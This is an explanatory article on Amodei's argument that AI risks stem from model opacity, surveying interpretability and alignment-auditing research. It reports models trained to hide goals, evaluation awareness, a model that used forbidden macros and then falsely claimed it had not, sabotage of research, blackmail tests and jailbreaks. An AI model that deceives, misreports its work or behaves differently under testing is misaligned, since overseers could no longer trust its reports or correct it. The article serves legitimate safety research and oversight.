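# Dario Amodei's claim that many AI risks are consequences of model opacity

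## What Amodei claimed in April 2025

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay he published on 24 April 2025, Dario Amodei argued that many of the risks and worries about generative AI are "ultimately consequences of" the opacity of its models, meaning that people can read every number in a model and still cannot say why it produces a given output. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can measure what their models do far better than they can explain it. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to close this gap by understanding what happens inside a model.

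Amodei's claim that many AI risks result from opacity is a claim about their cause. In the same sentence he proposed a remedy, writing that the risks "would be much easier to address if the models were interpretable". The rest of the essay adds a forecast that researchers have a real chance of learning to see inside models before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Someone could accept the claim about cause but doubt the remedy and the forecast, since knowing that opacity causes a problem does not make models interpretable. Interpretability could also help with risks that opacity did not cause, just as an X-ray helps a doctor treat a fracture that was not caused by a lack of X-rays. Amodei limited his claim to "many" risks, and his argument does not cover mass unemployment or the seizure of power by a dictator who controls AI, both of which he discussed at length in his January 2026 essay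 *The Adolescence of Technology*.

### Why a trained model is opaque

A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for that, and another programmer can find the code. Language models are trained instead. Developers choose a general design, collect an enormous amount of text and run a training algorithm, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Nobody decides what any single weight is for. When the finished model processes a sentence, it computes many more numbers, called activations. Developers can record all the weights and activations, but they have no account of what the calculation means.

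Amodei repeated a saying of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that generative AI systems are grown more than built. He compared them to a plant: a gardener supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape. Amodei called this lack of understanding of how a technology works essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He qualified the claim in his first footnote, which lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain among the things people understand in principle, and sometimes control, without understanding them in detail.

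### The argument, risk by risk

Most of the argument concerns misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims or take actions its developers did not intend. Amodei wrote that developers who cannot follow a model's internal mechanisms cannot predict such behaviour, and so they struggle to rule it out. He also argued that opacity leaves the debate short of evidence. Since nobody can observe a model in the middle of a deceitful computation, people argue in the abstract about whether training would reward deceit. Amodei sympathised both with those who find these arguments compelling and with those who find them laughable.

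Developers test how their models behave, but these tests cannot reliably detect deceit because a deceitful model would behave well under observation. Amodei compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it is obviously unreliable.

Amodei wrote that the nature of AI training makes it possible for models to develop an ability to deceive and an inclination to seek power. A fully transparent model could develop both from the same training, but its developers would have a chance to notice. Opacity therefore better explains why misalignment persists undetected than why it arises.

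Amodei also thought there was little evidence of deception at the time. Experimenters had got models to lie after somewhat artificial training, and some real-world behaviour looked vaguely like cheating on a test, but he knew of no evidence that models had a general intent to deceive in order to gain power. By January 2026, he was citing "ample evidence" that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, including examples of deception, blackmail and scheming.

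Amodei's concern about misuse was that models absorb dangerous knowledge, and that developers find it very hard to keep them from revealing it to someone who wants to make a biological or cyber weapon. Filters help, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and a developer learns that one exists only when somebody tries it. Amodei suggested that if developers could see inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge the model holds. A footnote restricts the point to models that a company runs on its own computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its guardrails, however well the developer understood them.

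Amodei also argued that opacity limits the commercial use of AI. Banks and operators of safety-critical systems may be unable to tolerate even a few bad mistakes, and developers cannot yet set firm bounds on the errors a model might make. Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they cannot leave those decisions to a system that nobody can explain. He added that scientists often cannot learn much biology from the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein data, because they cannot understand those patterns. He also said that opacity makes it hard to judge whether AI systems are or might become sentient, since training could teach them to report being fine when they are not.

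### From single neurons to circuits

Amodei supported the forecast with a short history of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer a model into parts and the steps they carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by researchers from several universities and companies, describes the field as seeking to understand the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals.

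A neural network is made up of neurons, simple units that each combine numbers from other units and pass on a result. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image models found individual neurons that respond to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels, and traced how some of them connect. The car neuron, for example, responds to wheel neurons firing below the car. When Olah, Amodei and their colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they found a few neurons this clear, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

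They settled on superposition as the explanation, meaning that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so single neurons mix several. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons can be treated as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, and researchers suppose that each concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, far more can be almost perpendicular. Any given passage of text involves only a few of the concepts a model has learned, so the slight overlap between them does little harm. This arrangement lets the model store more concepts, but makes it hard to understand by inspecting one neuron at a time.

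Sparse autoencoders, a technique Anthropic and others adapted from signal processing, are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to split a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They took the activations $\mathbf{x}$ from the middle of the model and had an encoder compute a strength for each candidate feature $i$:

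$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions, each weighted by its strength:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

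Training adjusts the quantities $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great deal of text:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|_2$$

The first term grows as the reconstruction gets worse, and the second grows with the total strength of the active features, weighted by $\lambda$. The autoencoder therefore does best when it accounts for each piece of text with few features. Here it used fewer than 300 on average, out of as many as 34 million. Researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, from the passages that activate it, rather than choosing the concepts in advance. Anthropic uses an AI model to do this labelling at scale.

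Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is the size of the largest autoencoder. About 65% of that autoencoder's features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving about 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues also could find features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked.

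Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The autoencoder results suggest how the number could be that large. The rarer a concept is in the training text, the larger the autoencoder must be before a feature appears for it, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs roughly a billion working features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set. They wrote that extracting every feature with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

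Researchers can also test a feature's label by turning the feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In a more telling case, Claude 3 Sonnet was asked to forget a word and replied that it had, though forgetting is impossible for a system of its design. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply, and when Templeton and colleagues set it to twice its maximum, the model wrote out the word and explained that it could not forget. They were careful about what such features prove, since a model may represent the concept of lying only because its training text included a lot about liars.

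Circuits are groups of connected features that together carry out a piece of the model's computation. Amodei's example, the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, comes from work that Anthropic had published the month before. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about that capital, which it correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out the state on the way or has merely memorised the answer. Their map of the computation shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and the features for naming a capital then activate features for saying "Austin".

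A map of this kind is a hypothesis, because Lindsey and colleagues drew it from a more readable substitute for the model, so they tested it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the push towards a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the push towards a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Then they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features stood for California, and put those in place of the Texas features in the original sentence. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step to reach its answer, although Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside it.

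But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what was happening in the model. Amodei acknowledged that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, though he expected there were millions. Researchers have since begun to automate this work. In *ADAG* (2026), software grouped and labelled the features behind the answer to the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Altering a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer from Austin to Texas, but altering many of the other groups hardly affected the output. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes language models that grade such maps, with the unstated Texas as the standard example of a hidden step.

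### Two targets and three proposals

Amodei conceded that none of this shows how to make a model safer. For that, he pointed to an exercise in which teams at Anthropic, some of them using interpretability tools, looked for a fault that colleagues had planted in a model. In the long run, he hoped for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit.

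Amodei gave two timelines for interpretability. Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also made a personal prediction about the mature technology, saying he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, it would become a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI". Neither amounts to a full explanation of how models work. Gülen (2025) implied something close to that in the headline *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, but reported the goal correctly in the article.

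Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, the MRI would come several years too late. The forecast is therefore conditional, and his proposals are meant to improve the odds that the MRI arrives in time.

He asked companies, academics and independent researchers to put more effort into interpretability. He wanted governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but thought it too early to mandate any particular test. He also favoured controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies could gain a lead of a year or two and use part of it to catch up on interpretability. In a footnote, he doubted that companies would slow down even with that lead unless they had compelling evidence of danger, and he expected interpretability to be the most likely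 source of such evidence. By January 2026 California and New York had passed transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Amodei wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected Anthropic's proposals on export controls.

### Limits in the footnotes, and a common misreading

In another footnote, Amodei wrote that he did not mean to imply that interpretability is the only tool for reducing risk. In a further one, he described how developers should use it. People who train a model on one set of examples test it on a second set that they have kept back, because a model can score well on familiar examples and still do badly on new ones. Amodei wanted interpretability to play the role of that second set for alignment. Ordinary training might teach a model to appear aligned, and inspecting its internals is an independent check only if nobody trains the model to pass the inspection. He therefore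 thought developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on features or circuits. He also thought they should avoid consulting the inspection too often during one training run, since each correction based on it trains the model slightly towards passing.

This is in some tension with the medical analogy in the main text, where a doctor scans, treats and scans again. Each repeat scan that guides a treatment makes the scan a less independent check. Templeton and colleagues had made the same comparison with a test set a year earlier, and added the condition that the analysis has to hold in situations unlike the ones researchers have studied.

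Some readers took Amodei to be saying that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. Neel Nanda, who led a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argued against that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He later amended the post to note that, on closer reading, this was a stronger claim than Amodei explicitly makes. In the amended introduction, Nanda attributes to Amodei the view that interpretability is *a* realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and still disagrees with it.

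The misreading is understandable, given what Amodei wrote about asking terrorists whether they are terrorists. The argument contrasts black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box methods, which also use its activations or weights. The reasoning is that a deceptive model can tell its examiners what they want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. But black-box methods include more than asking a model whether it is deceptive. Nanda lists several: having a second model read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers; editing that reasoning so that the model proceeds as if it had concluded it was not being tested; putting the same question to many copies and comparing the answers; and setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intent.

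In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei placed interpretability second among four kinds of defence against AI that acts on its own aims. The others were better training, monitoring of models in use with public disclosure of problems, and coordination through industry and law. He claimed that interpretability could in principle let developers deduce how a model would act in a situation they cannot test, as a watchmaker who opens a watch may find the weak part while the watch still keeps good time. Anthropic had by then begun to use interpretability in audits of new models before release, looking for signs of deception, scheming and power-seeking, and for models that behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

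## Finding hidden aims in a model

In early 2025, Anthropic ran the exercise that Amodei offered as a first practical trial. Researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue an aim it would not disclose, then asked colleagues who did not know the aim to find it. This kind of investigation, called an audit, looks for faults that a model's developers do not know about or have hidden for the exercise. Because Anthropic planted the fault, the exercise can test whether seeing inside a model helps people find misalignment, but not whether opacity lets misalignment develop in ordinary training.

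### A model trained to keep a secret

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. If the reward model has mistaken preferences, the chatbot can learn to satisfy those instead of its users. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such preferences and trained Claude to exploit them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives two examples: putting chocolate in recipes where it does not belong, and naming Python variables in a nonstandard style.

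The researchers trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper that described the preferences. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this, leaving out the other five to see whether the model would act on them anyway. Concealment was consistent with the aim, because one of the invented preferences was a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws from training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and their copy acted on the five omitted preferences. This suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a list of habits.

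Four teams investigated Anthropic's original model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so white-box methods may not fully explain their success. Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that AI auditors playing the same game with sparse autoencoders succeeded when the autoencoder's own training text included the invented documents, and failed when it did not. The tool may therefore have worked as a search engine for incriminating text. Someone auditing a real model may have no such text to find, because misalignment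 need not come from any particular document.

Anthropic's 2025 report *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives success rates for AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to success. The researchers had also used this test while developing the agents, so the rates may be inflated.

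Auditors could get the model to reveal information about its hidden aim without examining its internals. Anthropic had trained it to conceal the aim when it answered as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of the conversation. It revealed something about the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when auditors had it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour.

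Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained their copy harder not to confess, and both tricks stopped working. They did find a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on the invented documents and where the copy exploited a bias, for example by adding film recommendations to an unrelated answer. The autoencoder had not been trained on those documents, so the finding is better evidence for white-box methods than the original game. But they knew what they were looking for, and in the unmodified model the feature mostly responds to technical material such as chemistry. They did not run an audit, so they could not say whether the feature would have led anyone to the aim.

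### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, which produce a written description of a model's activations. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the activation verbaliser, takes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ from one layer at one point in a text and writes a description $z$ of them, less than 500 tokens long. The other, the activation reconstructor (AR), receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. If it can rebuild them accurately, the description must have carried much of the information in them. Training makes the average rebuilding error as small as possible:

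$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

This method minimises the same kind of error as a sparse autoencoder, but its intermediate representation is ordinary language instead of a list of features. The reconstructor is trained by direct correction, since the right answer is known. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to generate the kinds of descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions.

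Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both a head start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each, then trained the two modules on those guesses. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2\right]}$$

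Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the head start alone and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

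They then gave the tool to an AI auditor in the 2025 game. The auditor won if it established that the model's odd habits came from the model's knowledge of flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with the tool but no access to training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the tool, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

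This is much cleaner evidence that auditors can uncover a planted aim through the activations than the 2025 result was. But the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and they had help, because the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When the researchers used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular habits but never reward models. Someone looking for an unknown aim would not know which layer to choose. When auditors could search the text that contained the invented documents, they did well with search alone, and the new tool added nothing.

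### Unspoken suspicion of tests

Anthropic also used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one of the company's standard tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, and researchers check whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning did not mention that the scenario might be a test. But the description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

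To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random points from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of an evaluation. In a test of destructive actions during coding, 16% of transcripts met this criterion, although the model never voiced the suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

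Amodei objected to relying on behaviour because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. The audit gave Anthropic a way to tell which of its reassuring results deserve less weight. Anthropic could not have learned this from Opus 4.6's answers or written reasoning. The audit did not show that Opus 4.6 would have misbehaved outside a test.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model took a scenario for a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure by changing conditions that should affect it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the measure fell or stayed level on all of them. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the concept of a test and fell when they pushed them away from it. They concluded that the method detects unspoken suspicion, but that its percentages are useful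 only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because sampling 50 points from several thousand tokens can easily miss the relevant passage.

### Errors in the descriptions

The descriptions contain many falsehoods. For example, the verbaliser may name a chronicle that a text about Korean history never mentions. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a statement about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring points in the text. Both findings are based on claims about the text, and may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

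They therefore advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

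Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. Odd answers became much more common. The effect is fragile, since the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the set-up and did not reappear in the public version of the model.

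Two further results are less encouraging. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* trained a natural language autoencoder for a small open model, starting from entirely implausible guesses. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate rebuilding is therefore no evidence that a description is true, and what the descriptions say may depend a good deal on the initial guesses. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

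Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name other limits. The verbaliser is itself a language model and could infer things that the activations do not contain. It may be impossible to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every point it reads, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

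### Black-box tools on 56 models

The 2025 game involved one model with one aim. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They gave an AI auditor one extra tool at a time and allowed it ten guesses per investigation. *AuditBench* predates natural language autoencoders, so its white-box tools were older.

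| Tools available to the auditor | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many openings of a raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many prompts and has the target reply as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many prompts and the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
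| Chat, plus adjustment of the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where researchers had planted the behaviour through invented documents and used the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. The rate barely changed on models where they had planted the behaviour through example conversations. The model in the 2025 game had also learned its biases from invented documents, so that result may overstate what interpretability can do in general.

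Some of the shortfall is due to the auditing agent. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that when a tool produced good clues, the agent sometimes ignored them, lost them among irrelevant ones or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. A more skilled auditor might learn more from the same white-box tools.

Black-box audits work well when a model doesn't try to hide its aims. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher correctly classified all five models within two hours using transcripts from an automated auditor. The auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but that evidence was lost when it averaged over thousands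 of conversations. The study did not test saboteurs that hide their aims.

### Nanda's argument and the replies

Neel Nanda argued in May 2025, before most of this evidence existed, that interpretability would not reliably find deception. He thought people who stress the flaws of black-box methods overlooked equally deep flaws in interpretability. Tools such as sparse autoencoders introduce errors and miss things. Researchers also have no ground truth about what a model is doing, so they rely on indirect measures and struggle to tell how much they have understood.

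Nanda's most important point is that an auditor who finds no sign of deception may be looking at an honest model or may have missed the relevant circuit. He asked whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. He was therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe. The audit results fit this view. A tool with a 15% success rate is worth having, but its user learns very little when it finds nothing.

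Nanda suggested, as a rough figure, that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He did not expect black-box methods to reach it either. His pessimism was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he hedged it because he felt unable to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He concluded that interpretability should be one of several imperfect defences, and that it adds value as long as its errors differ from those of the other methods.

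One commenter on his post tried to get around the problem of absence by suggesting that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, discarding any deception in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address.

A stronger reply was that companies work much harder to make a chatbot's answers sound friendly and honest than researchers do with a test model. Answers may therefore be a worse guide to a commercial model than experiments suggest, while its internals remain comparatively informative. Nanda agreed in principle, and said he had listed black-box methods that he thought could work despite such training. The results of *AuditBench* only partly support this reply. Better training against confession removed much of the gain from black-box tools on models trained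 on example conversations, but white-box tools did not take their place.

A third commenter pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same results on every test, developers cannot use those results to tell them apart. This is true of the tests developers have already run, but the two models must still behave differently in some situation, so a better test could expose the dangerous one if someone thinks of it in time.

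From the other side, one commenter who shared Nanda's doubts questioned whether evidence from inside a model would convince other people that it was deceptive. Failure to convince them would be a setback for Amodei, who had argued that opacity makes it hard to get definitive evidence of AI's risks and so to rally support for addressing them.

### Two tests that each miss one in ten

Some invented numbers show why both men value an independent signal. Suppose a developer has 1,000 faulty models and two tests, each of which misses 10% of them. The share that slips past both is

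$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

Test A misses 100 of the 1,000 models. If the two tests' errors are independent, test B misses 10% of those 100, so 10 models, or 1% of the total, pass both tests. If the tests fail on exactly the same models, B misses all 100 and adding it gains the developer nothing. If B misses half of the 100, 50 models pass both tests.

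A model that recognises when it is being tested could pass many behavioural tests for that same reason, so the tests would tend to make the same error. Reading the model's activations might catch what those tests miss, which is the argument for Amodei's idea of using interpretability as an independent check.

But audits can make independent errors without looking inside the model. One black-box tool in *AuditBench* gave the auditor summaries of conversations from a separate red-teaming program. Auditors with those summaries succeeded slightly less often overall than auditors with chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%). However, they identified models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for auditors with chat alone. They did much worse on a behaviour concerning animal welfare, with 37 successes against 60. A developer who ran both kinds of audit separately and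 pooled the results could catch more than either would alone.

Neither a 1% nor a 10% miss rate guarantees that a faulty model will be caught. Even if the tests' errors are independent, 10 of every 1,000 faulty models get through, and only a third independent test of the same quality would bring that down to one. Nanda's 99.9% refers to stopping catastrophes, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how demanding his standard is. Real tests also miss far more than one in ten, and researchers know the tests' error rates only for faults they planted themselves.

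### Reasoning that models do not write down

Nanda thought that reading the chain of thought was an easier first step than interpretability for the powerful systems likely to come before superintelligence. He knew that written reasoning can misrepresent what a model is doing, but he argued that a model probably needs to write out its intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability, so important information should appear in them. One commenter doubted that this would last, because future models may reason in internal numbers that people cannot read.

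By 2026 there were signs that models' written reasoning was already leaving things out. One was the unspoken suspicion of tests in Opus 4.6. Another came from the training of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one task forbade macros, which are small stored programs, but the model used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no mention of this in what the model wrote.

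*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes tests in which Anthropic set models up partway through an attempt to compromise research. Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When it did, its outputs were much more likely to be unfaithful to its written reasoning. That is a bad sign for honesty, but a monitor should still read the chain of thought, because it may reveal a plan that the output conceals.

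Training can make a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, less trustworthy. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts but keep the behaviour. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well aligned Anthropic's current models are. Later models could learn the same behaviour if developers use the affected models to start their training. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's own risk report does not rely heavily on reading chains of thought.

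These findings weaken Nanda's comparison but don't reverse it. His argument was about hard tasks that need many written steps, and neither suspecting a test nor adding a false line to a script is hard in that way. Reading a chain of thought also still takes far less compute than generating hundreds of tokens for every point in a transcript. But a clean chain of thought is now less reassuring, because the incriminating part may be missing from what the monitor can read, which is the problem Nanda raised about interpretability.

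## Detecting harmful requests, and the doubts about reverse-engineering

Someone auditing a model for a hidden aim doesn't know what the aim is. Developers trying to prevent misuse have an easier job in one respect, because they can list the kinds of request they fear and collect examples. But users disguise such requests with jailbreaks. Amodei hoped that interpretability might let developers block all jailbreaks.

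### A plain probe against sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published a test that bears on this hope. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and wanted to know whether they help with a task that is useful in its own right. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

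They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To build one, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer. They then look for a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for the rest:

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

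The probe flags a prompt when $s$ passes a chosen threshold. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ define a direction in activation space. Training finds that direction from the labels alone, so nobody has to know which concepts it combines or how the model uses them.

The rival classifiers could use only one or a few autoencoder features. Smith and colleagues expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because an unrestricted probe may rely on accidental differences between the two sets of examples, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should rely on ones such as danger or violence.

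They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench and ordinary instructions from one called Alpaca. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks. They also made some alarming texts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocuous rewordings that the training set lacked. The score was the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one:

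$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\left(s(\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmful}}) > s(\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmless}})\right)$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to outperform it. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

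Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its performance fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, compared with less than 0.003 on familiar ones. They suspected a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Accidental patterns may also have features of their own, in which case limiting the number of features would not exclude them.

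The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing an accidental pattern in the training data. One of the best features for telling the two training sets apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such patterns before the final comparison, which probably helped the probe as well. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could expose accidental patterns about as well, and they could not get a consistent gain from adding autoencoders to other classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an artificial test in which the true features were known. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found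 the right concepts.

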